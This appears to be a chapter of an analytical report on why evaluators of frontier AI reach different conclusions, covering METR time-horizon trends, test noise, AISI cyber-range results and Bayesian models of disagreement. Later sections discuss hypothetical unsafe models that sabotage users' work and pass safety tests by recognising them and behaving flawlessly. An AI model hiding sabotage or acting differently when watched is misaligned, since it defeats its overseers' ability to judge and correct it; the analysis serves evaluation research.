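In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated how fast time horizons were growing, after expanding its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The last column shows each new trend extended for a year.

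| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in that set, had a time horizon of about 5.3 hours. A year of growth would raise that to 19 hours at the slowest of these rates and 93 hours at the fastest. Two evaluators who accept every measurement METR has published could still make these different forecasts, depending on whether they think the rate changed around 2024. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability did accelerate around then, at about the time developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI adds that progress may not have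 sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

The measured rate also depends on the test. When METR switched to a new set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models were the same. On the new tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 57% and 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Both doubling times lie within the uncertainty range of the original estimate.

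### A forecast that failed early

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By early March, Cotra's guess for the end of the year had risen to over 100 hours.

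The measurement alone was weak evidence that the forecast used the wrong rate, even though the error looks like a sign of one. Starting from 5.3 hours, two and a half months of growth gives 7 hours if the doubling time is 196 days and 9.7 hours if it is 89 days. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both. A rough calculation from the lower half of that interval gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2 in favour of the faster rate.

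Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and had other reasons for revising. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, and AI agents had completed some tightly specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) was more cautious, saying that nobody could yet tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

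More releases would normally show which forecast was right, but the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current measurements, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The competing forecasts for the end of the year were 19 hours and 93 hours, both above that limit, so the test could not reliably decide between them.

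In November, METR published results from an updated set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months. That rate gives tenfold growth in a year, which is between the two January extremes. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of her March guess, with six weeks of the year left. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks.

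### What the recent rate says about the next year

Evaluators who agree on the recent rate can still disagree about whether it will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, estimates current growth at about tenfold a year. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, will by then take up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets.

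Past measurements only help so much in predicting when growth will slow. METR fits an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It also notes that the early part of a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, looks just like an exponential. When a logistic is fitted to early data alone, tiny changes in the measurements can produce very different ceilings.

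From August to October 2026, METR used access to Anthropic's internal data to investigate why progress had sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. A document that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

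METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both explanations can fit the same past growth, but they imply different futures. If AI assistance is the main cause, growth could speed up again, because each better model helps to build the next one. If spending is the main cause, growth should slow when budgets grow more slowly. Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

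Naam's main objection is that benchmark tasks are the wrong thing to extrapolate. Using OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure himself to correct for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Staff may also give harder work to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. But if he is right, and Ana correctly learned the growth rate for benchmark tasks while Ben correctly learned the rate for everyday research, their forecasts of what AI will do inside a company would still move further apart every month.

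## How far apart can noisy tests keep evaluators?

Ana and Ben can agree on the prior, the rate of change and the reliability of the test, and still reach different estimates because each runs a separate test. Suppose both think there is a 20% chance that checkpoint 1 can break into networks, and each gives it one attempt at the network test. Ana's attempt passes, so her estimate rises to 67%. Ben's attempt fails, so his falls to 5%. If each had seen both results, both would estimate 31%. When a checkpoint has the capability, one of two separate attempts passes and the other fails 32% of the time.

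### Shared and private noise

Test noise is shared when both evaluators see the same result, and private when each sees only their own. Shared noise moves Ana's and Ben's estimates in the same direction, so it makes both wrong without creating a gap between them, whereas private noise does create a gap.

Suppose Ana and Ben are tracking a capability level with the Kalman filter, and both use the gain K. Each tests every new checkpoint separately. Ana's score is off by u and Ben's by v, where u and v are independent and each has variance r. Subtracting Ben's update from Ana's gives

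new gap = (1 − K) × old gap + K(u − v).

As before, each round of testing removes a share K of the old gap, but now it also adds some new disagreement. Since u − v has variance 2r, the variance V of the gap settles where

V = (1 − K)²V + 2rK², which gives V = 2rK/(2 − K).

With r = 4 and K = 0.39, V is 1.94, so Ana's and Ben's estimates typically differ by 1.4 points, however many checkpoints they test.

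With a fixed model, this gap would shrink toward zero with more tests. If neither Ana nor Ben has a strong prior, each estimate is close to the average of that person's own n scores, so the gap has variance 2r/n. It is typically 1.4 points after four tests and 0.3 after a hundred. When the model drifts, the gap stays about as large as it would be after four tests of a fixed model.

Faster drift makes evaluators forget their priors sooner, but it also makes them rely more on their latest private result. The noise variance is 4 throughout the table.

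| Typical training step | Long-run gain | Share of a gap in priors left after five checkpoints | Lasting gap from private noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.15 | 45% | 0.8 points |
| 1 point | 0.39 | 8% | 1.4 points |
| 2 points | 0.62 | 0.8% | 1.9 points |

Longer tests narrow the gap, but less for a changing model than for a fixed one. If Ana and Ben each do a hundred times as many independent runs, the gap for a fixed model shrinks to a tenth of its size. For a model with a typical step of 1 point, it shrinks only to about a fifth, from 1.4 points to 0.27, because both evaluators now base their estimates almost entirely on the latest test.

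Kayaalp, Bordignon and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Bayesian Learning of Dynamic States*, describe a similar contrast in networks of agents who make private observations and share their beliefs with their neighbours. The agents come to agree on the truth if it is fixed, but may not if it changes before information can spread through the network. For processes whose starting point loses influence exponentially fast, the paper proves that each agent's distance from an ideal observer who sees all the data stays within a limit, though that limit need not be zero.

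### Noise from runs and noise from tasks

The formula assumes that the noise in each test is independent. But evaluators usually give each new checkpoint the same tasks, and an unrepresentative set of tasks can cause the same error every time.

The success of OpenAI's GPT-5 depends heavily on the task. METR reports that among tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the tests adds information only about the tasks with mixed results.

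Suppose Ana wants to know GPT-5's success rate on all tasks of this length, and the mixed third have a 50% success rate. The variance between tasks is then 1/6, and the variance between runs of the same task averages 1/12. If she tests T tasks with m runs each, the variance of her error is

(1/6 + 1/(12m))/T.

Ben does the same number of tasks and runs, either on Ana's tasks or on his own.

| Test | Ana's typical error | Gap if Ben uses the same tasks | Gap if Ben uses different tasks |
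|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 1 run each | 9.1 points | 7.5 points | 12.9 points |
| 30 tasks, 6 runs each | 7.8 points | 3.0 points | 11.0 points |
| 30 tasks, 100 runs each | 7.5 points | 0.7 points | 10.6 points |
| 180 tasks, 1 run each | 3.7 points | 3.0 points | 5.3 points |

With thousands of runs on the same 30 tasks, Ana and Ben would agree almost perfectly, but both would typically be 7.5 percentage points from the truth. Running 180 tasks once each halves the error compared with running 30 tasks six times each. If Ana runs the 30 tasks six times each but treats her 180 runs as independent, she will report an error of 3.7 points when it is actually 7.8.

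If Ana and Ben use different tasks, the gap between their estimates can last even when the model doesn't change. Suppose Ana's tasks always make a model look 1 point more capable than it is, and Ben's 1 point less. The gap settles at 2 points whatever the gain, because each estimate ends up off by the full bias of its own test.

Evaluators who all use the same kind of task can also miss the same weaknesses. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. More runs on coding tasks that a computer can check would not have revealed either weakness.

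### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

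The success rate doubled, but ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint is better at this task. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, chance would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly with a probability of 0.37 (Fisher's exact test). Two organisations testing the same checkpoint could also get results this different. If its true success rate were 45% and each organisation made ten attempts, their totals would differ by three or more about 26% of the time.

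Suppose Ana and Ben see both of AISI's results and start with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely. Ben thinks the checkpoints are effectively the same model, so he pools the runs and estimates

(1 + 9)/(2 + 20) = 45%.

Ana thinks the newer checkpoint is a new model and uses only its own ten attempts, so she estimates

(1 + 6)/(2 + 10) = 58%.

If they had counted each old attempt as half a new one, they would both have estimated 50%.

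The results barely help to decide between these approaches. They are about 1.16 times as probable if the two checkpoints have unrelated success rates as they are if the rates are identical, so someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely would now put the probability of unrelated rates at 54%. Ana and Ben's estimates therefore differ by 13 percentage points almost entirely because of what they believed about the new checkpoint before AISI tested it.

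A p-value of 0.37 isn't evidence that the checkpoints are equally capable either. If Ana gives the two success rates separate uniform priors, she should be 90% sure that the newer checkpoint's rate is higher. AISI also found that the newer checkpoint solved a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never solved it. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, even without a new release.

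AISI would need more attempts, over 40 on each checkpoint, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% success rate and a 60% one at the usual 5% significance level. It allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) per attempt, so 40 attempts could use 4 billion.

Counting completed steps gives evaluators more information from each expensive attempt than recording only success or failure, because two models that never finish can still differ clearly in how far they get. The April checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But the steps within an attempt are not independent. If a model gets stuck at step 10, evaluators don't learn whether it could do step 20.

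### Measurement error and progress per release

The noise in METR's time horizons is about as large as the progress from one leading model to the next. The table shows two of METR's estimates from January 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.0 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.1 doublings |

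Claude Opus 4.5 measured about 0.6 doublings above GPT-5. An interval 2.1 doublings wide corresponds to a standard error of about 0.5, so the measured progress is barely larger than the typical error in either estimate.

This comparison makes progress look harder to detect than it is. METR gave both models the same tasks, so a task that is unusually easy for AI models probably raises both time horizons, and part of the error cancels in the comparison. The confidence intervals don't reflect this because METR calculates each model's interval separately. A trend across many models is also easier to detect than a difference between two. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which easily rules out zero growth.

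If Ben's organisation built its own set of tasks, equally large but independent of METR's, there would be no such cancellation between its estimate for a model and METR's. The two estimates would typically differ by about 0.75 doublings, or a factor of 1.7. Much of that difference would probably carry over to the next model, because each organisation would keep using its own tasks.

The noise also grows as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. The 5.3-to-66-hour interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." An evaluator who tracks these results with a Kalman filter should therefore use a smaller gain for a result this noisy.

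AISI faces the same problem with its separate set of cyber tasks, only six of which would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Suppose a model either always solves or always fails each long task. A model that can solve only 61% of long tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving all six, and rerunning them would add no information.

### Different test set-ups

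Two evaluators can get different scores for the same checkpoint on the same tasks because they use different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, passes it the results of its actions and determines when the run ends. METR compared its own system, Vivaria, with AISI's open-source system, Inspect, by running five models on the same tasks in both.

| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria | Time horizon with Inspect |
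|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Some of these differences are noise between runs. When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 differed significantly between Vivaria and Inspect, and both did better in Vivaria. Their advantage almost vanished on METR's newer tasks, where o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. METR thinks changes in the tasks and random variation explain most of the differences between its old and new estimates.

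A harness could matter much more on long tasks. Suppose Ana's harness lets a model save notes as it works and Ben's doesn't, so the same checkpoint completes 90% of a set of long tasks for Ana and 60% for Ben. If Ben has tested every company's models with his harness, his score is better for comparing them. Someone estimating what a well-equipped user could do with the checkpoint would have more reason to use Ana's score.

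AISI also has to choose between comparability and realism. When it estimates time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do, but without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

AISI has also found that recent models benefit more than older ones from higher token limits. So if Ana allows 100 million tokens and Ben allows 2.5 million, their estimates could move further apart with each new checkpoint, even if they always test the same checkpoint. Better statistics cannot remove this gap, because Ana and Ben are measuring the model's performance under different token limits.

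### What better statistics can reduce

METR and AISI both use hierarchical resampling to avoid treating all their runs as independent. METR's tasks, about 230 in total, belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the time horizon from this sample. It repeats this many times and uses the middle 95% of the estimates as the confidence interval. This makes the interval reflect the uncertainty better but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

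Hierarchical models use results from other AI models to improve each estimate. METR normally fits a separate time horizon and slope for each AI model, where the slope describes how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) tried fitting a single slope for all models, and tested each method by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results. The common slope made the best predictions, which suggests that the separate slopes were partly fitting noise. A full hierarchical model would let the slopes differ but pull each one towards the average, more strongly for models with less informative results.

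Fitting separate slopes can lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. METR's usual method gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell to 9 hours. The usual curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make it slope more gently. A gentler curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, which gives the model a longer time horizon.

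METR also tried a beta-binomial model, which accounts for repeated attempts at the same task tending to succeed or fail together. Reasonable choices of curve changed Opus 4.6's time horizon by a factor of about 1.5. Using only METR's private tasks reduced it from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public tasks. So Ana and Ben could download the same results and publish quite different time horizons without either making a mistake.

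Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thinks take 8 hours or longer, and it calculates that about 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true ones. The longest estimates in such a list are likely to be too high, which would inflate the time horizons of the best models. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the time horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise.

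| Method, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each model | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Common slope | about 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |

The correction brings the two methods into close agreement, but both corrected figures depend on the same assumptions about the noise. In METR's simulations, adding as much noise as the data probably already contain raised the time horizon by between 0% and 150%. METR warns against relying much on the corrected figures.

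Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. In METR's model, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using results from 26 AI models, Fithian finds that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who ignores this could mistake a rise in time horizon across similarly difficult tasks for a burst of progress. Fithian's time horizons also predicted held-out results better.

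Ana and Ben still need to know how much of the variation between checkpoints is noise. They can estimate this by testing one checkpoint twice. The difference between the two scores has variance 2r, while the difference between the scores of successive checkpoints has variance q + 2r, where q is the variance of a training step. Subtracting the first variance from the second gives q.

With q = 1 and r = 4, evaluators would be comparing variances of 8 and 9. Even with twenty pairs of each kind, their estimate of q would typically be off by about 4, when the true value is 1. Doing a hundred times as many independent runs would reduce r to 0.04 and the typical error to about 0.3. So evaluators can't use a few short tests of each checkpoint to estimate how fast the model is changing, and they also need longer tests to choose the right gain.

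A score can also move up and down between neighbouring checkpoints without any lasting change in the model's capability. Retesting one checkpoint doesn't detect this, because every run uses the same saved version. Ana can save several checkpoints close together, test them all and average the scores. Ben can do this only if the developer gives him those checkpoints. If he gets just one, that version may happen to be unusually good or bad, and his estimate may then differ from Ana's however many times he tests it.

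## Why can the same test result move evaluators in different directions?

More runs reduce test noise, but they may not help if Ana and Ben disagree about what a result means. Suppose they want to know whether checkpoint 1 is unsafe, meaning it would sometimes sabotage its users' work. Both put the probability at 20%. The developer gives the checkpoint a set of tasks with opportunities for sabotage, and it behaves flawlessly. Ana's estimate falls to 6.5% and Ben's rises to 30%, although neither has made a mistake.

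### A flawless result

Ana and Ben agree on how likely each kind of model is to get a flawless result. A safe model gets one with probability 0.5, because it often makes an innocent error that looks like sabotage. An unsafe model gets one with probability 0.05 if it doesn't recognise the test, and 0.95 if it does, because it then avoids anything suspicious.

They disagree only about r, the chance that an unsafe model would recognise the test. Ana says 10% and Ben says 90%. Then

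P(flawless | unsafe) = 0.95r + 0.05(1 − r),

which is 0.14 for Ana and 0.86 for Ben. Dividing by the safe model's 0.5 gives likelihood ratios of 0.28 and 1.72. Ana thinks a flawless result is more typical of a safe model, and Ben thinks it is suspiciously good. For someone who puts r at 50%, the result isn't evidence either way.

How further flawless results change evaluators' risk estimates depends on how the model recognises tests. Suppose a given checkpoint either always recognises this kind of test or never does.

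| Flawless tests in a row | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 45% |
| 5 | 38% | 85% |
| 10 | 94% | 99% |

Ana's estimate reverses because a safe model would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing ten flawless results in a row. The three kinds of model produce flawless results at different rates, so evaluators can tell from a long record which kind they are testing, and their estimates converge.

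Suppose recognition happens by chance on each test, and Ana and Ben are both certain of their values of r. After ten flawless results, Ana's estimate is practically zero and Ben's is 98%. Neither had allowed for a model that is flawless every time, so each favors the model with the nearest rate they consider possible, which is the safe model for Ana (50%) and the unsafe model for Ben (86%). Each has ruled out a rate that the other allows, and under the consensus-or-polarization law, the estimates of people who do this can keep diverging forever.

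### When safe models are flawless too

The developer might try to improve the test by removing the tasks on which safe models make mistakes. A safe model now gets a flawless result with probability 0.95, the same as an unsafe model that recognises the test. Whether a checkpoint recognises the test is again a fixed trait.

| Flawless tests in a row | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 18.5% |
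| 2 | 2.5% | 18.4% |
| No limit | 2.4% | 18.4% |

The tests quickly rule out an unsafe model that doesn't recognise them. They can't separate the two kinds of model that remain, so the estimates settle at

0.2r/(0.8 + 0.2r).

Ana and Ben started with the same estimate of the risk that the model is unsafe, and their estimates moved apart when they saw the same evidence. Their predictions have converged, but Ben's odds that the model is unsafe remain nine times Ana's because the data cannot tell the hypotheses apart.

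These tests provide evidence about safety, unlike the tests in the earlier case, which didn't measure the disposition. How much evidence they provide depends on a second unknown, r, that they don't reveal.

### How a small doubt can prevent agreement

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that a lasting gap does not require a disagreement as large as 10% versus 90%, because even a tiny doubt about the meaning of results can be enough to cause one.

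In the standard case, each evaluator is certain how accurate a test is. Suppose each run of a test either raises an alarm or doesn't. If the accuracy is 80%, an unsafe model raises an alarm in 80% of runs and a safe one in 20%. Ana is certain that the accuracy is 80%, and Ben is certain that it is 75%. If 80% of a long series of runs raise an alarm, Ben attributes the extra alarms to luck. On either figure, an unsafe model is far more likely than a safe one to produce so many alarms, so both conclude that the model is unsafe.

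Liang points out that someone with such certainty who sees an alarm on every run becomes ever surer that future alarms will come only 80% of the time. In practice, people start to doubt the test. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest faulty instruments.

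Suppose Ana and Ben are each slightly unsure how accurate the test is. Ana puts 99% of her probability on accuracies between 79% and 81% and spreads the other 1% evenly from 0 to 100%. Ben does the same, but with his 99% between 74% and 76%. An accuracy below 50% would mean that safe models set off more alarms than unsafe ones.

After a very long series of runs, luck no longer matters, and the share of runs with an alarm, ρ, works like a single piece of evidence. An unsafe model produces the share ρ if the accuracy is ρ, and a safe model produces it if the accuracy is 1 − ρ. The likelihood ratio in favour of "unsafe" is therefore

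f(ρ)/f(1 − ρ),

where f is the evaluator's probability density for the accuracy.

If ρ is 80%, this ratio is 4,951 for Ana, and her estimate rises from 20% to 99.9%. For Ben, accuracies of 80% and 20% are both outside the range he expected and equally improbable. His ratio is therefore 1, so he treats the test as uninformative and his estimate stays at 20%. If ρ is 75%, Ben's estimate rises to almost 100% and Ana's stays at 20%.

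Before any test, then, Ana and Ben are each about 99% sure that they will learn the truth and that their estimates will end up far apart. Even if the doubt shrinks from 1% to 0.1% and both ranges become ten times narrower, Ben stays at 20% and Ana ends up even more certain. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every standard model, some vanishingly small doubt keeps evaluators apart in this way.

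The disagreement can take a long time to appear. Here are the two estimates when exactly 80% of runs raise an alarm.

| Runs | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 66% |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | 21% |
| No limit | 99.9% | 20% |

Ben can still explain the difference between 75% and 80% as luck after 100 runs, but not after 2,000. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a period of near-agreement always occurs if the doubt is small enough and the people would agree without it. Evaluators who stop after a few hundred runs might never notice the problem. But if Ben had expected an accuracy of about 60%, his estimate would already be back at 22% after 100 runs.

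### Which doubts matter

Under the theorem, some small doubts prevent agreement, but many others don't. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the work, shows that doubt about the size of the accuracy does not prevent agreement by itself. If both people are certain that the accuracy is above 50%, they eventually agree, even if they have no idea whether it is 55% or 95%. Disagreement can persist when they think the results might point the wrong way.

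Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a test's accuracy is 70% with probability 0.95 and 30% with probability 0.05, and that 70% of runs raise an alarm. The likelihood ratio never exceeds 0.95/0.05 = 19, however many runs they observe. If Ana's initial risk estimate was 20% and Ben's was 5%, they end up at 83% and 50%. The remaining gap comes from their different priors about the model, and it would shrink to zero if their shared doubt about the test did. A large gap can persist as that doubt approaches zero only if the evaluators also expect different accuracies.

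Agreement also depends on how an evaluator's doubt is distributed. In the 80% and 75% example, Ben thought all accuracies outside his range equally likely. If his beliefs instead follow a narrow bell curve around 75%, he considers an accuracy of 80% improbable but 20% far more improbable, so he still concludes that the model is unsafe. Acemoglu and colleagues show that agreement holds under small doubts if their distribution has thin tails, as the normal and exponential distributions do. It fails with fat-tailed distributions, such as the Pareto and t-distributions, which give very surprising values a higher probability.

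For a Pareto distribution they calculate how large the gap is. Suppose Ana and Ben start at 50%, expect accuracies p₁ and p₂, and have very little doubt. Each expects a final gap of

x^(−α)/(x^(−α) + y^(−α)), where x = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and y = |p₁ − p₂|,

and a smaller α means fatter tails. With α = 2, expected accuracies of 80% and 75% leave a gap of 0.8 percentage points, while 80% and 60% leave 20 points. Evaluators with roughly similar views of a test may therefore have little to worry about. Fat tails are probably the more realistic assumption for AI tests, though, because they arise when people are unsure how uncertain they should be. A t-distribution, for instance, is what a bell curve becomes when its width is unknown.

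### Rational polarization and biased reading

Psychologists have often treated movement in opposite directions as a sign of irrationality. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one supporting each side. Both groups became more convinced of their original view.

*Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, 2014) explains when the same result can move Bayesians in different directions. If the only unknown is whether the hypothesis is true, and two people agree how likely each result is in either case, a result must move them in the same direction. This need not hold if a third variable affects what the result means. In the first flawless test, that variable was whether the model recognised the test. In the paper's new experiment, people tended to move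 in the directions the Bayesian analysis predicted.

Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, analyzes continuous scores, each of which is the true value plus a fixed, unknown bias and random noise. From a long record of scores, an evaluator can learn the sum of the true value and the bias, but not either one separately.

Suppose Ana and Ben both expect a safety level of 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and a bias of 0, with a standard deviation of 20. The scores average 80. Their estimates of the safety level move by a share

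w = (100 + c)/(100 + 400 + 2c)

of the 30-point surprise, where c is the covariance they assume between safety and bias. Ana thinks the two are unrelated, so c = 0, w = 0.2, and she ends up at 56. Ben thinks less safe models are better at inflating their scores, with a correlation of −0.8. Then c = −160 and w = −1/3, so he ends up at 40.

Suen calls Ben's response defiant learning, which can happen even when the scores are unbiased. If the true safety level is 80, unlimited accurate scores move Ben's estimate from 30 points too low to 40 points too low. Defiant learning also widens existing disagreements. Two people with Ben's covariance who start 10 points apart end up 13 apart, while two with Ana's end up 8 apart.

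Someone who wants to dismiss a test could use the same arguments in bad faith, or without noticing. The difference lies in how they would have treated the opposite result. A Bayesian's possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is, must average out to the prior. In the first example, Ben expected a flawless result with probability 57%, and

0.57 × 30% + 0.43 × 6.5% ≈ 20%.

So a flawed result would have had to reassure Ben, and it would have raised Ana's estimate to 30%. If Ben would have become more worried after either result, no values of r and the other probabilities could justify his reasoning. Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's 1999 model of confirmatory bias describes such people, who sometimes misread evidence against their current view as evidence for it. Evaluators can guard against this by writing down before a test what they would conclude from each possible result.

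### Keeping track of several unknowns

Even people who read every result correctly can polarize if they simplify what they remember. *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2018) studies people who learn about two things at once from a single number.

Suppose each test of checkpoint 1 has two separate exercises, one in finding software flaws and one in writing code that exploits them. A model with the relevant skill solves an exercise 80% of the time, and a model without it 20%. The developer publishes only the number solved (0, 1 or 2). Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that the checkpoint has the flaw-finding skill and a 40% chance that it has the exploit-writing skill, while Ben puts these chances at 40% and 60%.

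A total of 0 or 2 moves Ana's and Ben's estimates in the same direction. A total of 1 doesn't show which exercise the model solved, so Ana suspects the first and Ben the second. Ana's probability that the model solved the first exercise moves to 63%, and Ben's moves to 37%. For the second exercise, hers moves to 37% and his to 63%.

If the checkpoint has just one of the skills, most totals will be 1. If Ana and Ben were full Bayesians, they would learn that it has exactly one skill but never which one. Ana would end up 69% confident that it is flaw-finding, and Ben 31%. But the people in Loh and Phelan's model store only the two separate probabilities and treat the skills as independent after every result. They forget that evidence for one skill should now count against the other. In the long run, Ana becomes certain that the checkpoint can only find flaws, and Ben becomes certain that it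 can only write exploits.

The evaluators' estimates stay apart because the test results cannot identify the truth, and simplified memory widens that gap into complete polarization. If the success rates in the two exercises differed slightly, a full Bayesian would eventually learn the truth, but Loh and Phelan prove that someone who simplifies in this way can still become certain of the wrong answer. If the checkpoint has both skills or neither, even the simplified method works.

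Risk reports can lose the same information if they give separate probabilities for "unsafe" and "recognises the test". After many flawless results in the second safety test, both Ana and Ben should be almost certain that if the checkpoint is unsafe, it recognises the test. The separate probabilities don't record that link, so the next evaluator to use them would start from the wrong prior.

### Evaluation awareness

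Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have reported that leading models can often do this better than chance. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario is probably a test, and in some experiments models behaved better when they treated the scenario as a test.

These findings make it hard to defend an r close to zero, but they don't settle its value. Evaluators need to estimate the chance that an unsafe model would recognise a particular test and act on that recognition, and most of the evidence comes from models not known to be unsafe. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. So Ana and Ben could read all of this research and still have quite different values of r.

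Training adds another difficulty because more capable checkpoints may be better at recognizing tests. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that r is 10% for checkpoint 1, 50% for checkpoint 2 and 90% for checkpoint 3. Their initial estimate for each checkpoint is 20%, and each checkpoint gets a flawless result on the first version of the test. The same result lowers their estimate to 6.5% for checkpoint 1, leaves it at 20% for checkpoint 2 and raises it to 30% for checkpoint 3.

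### One set of runs and three time horizons

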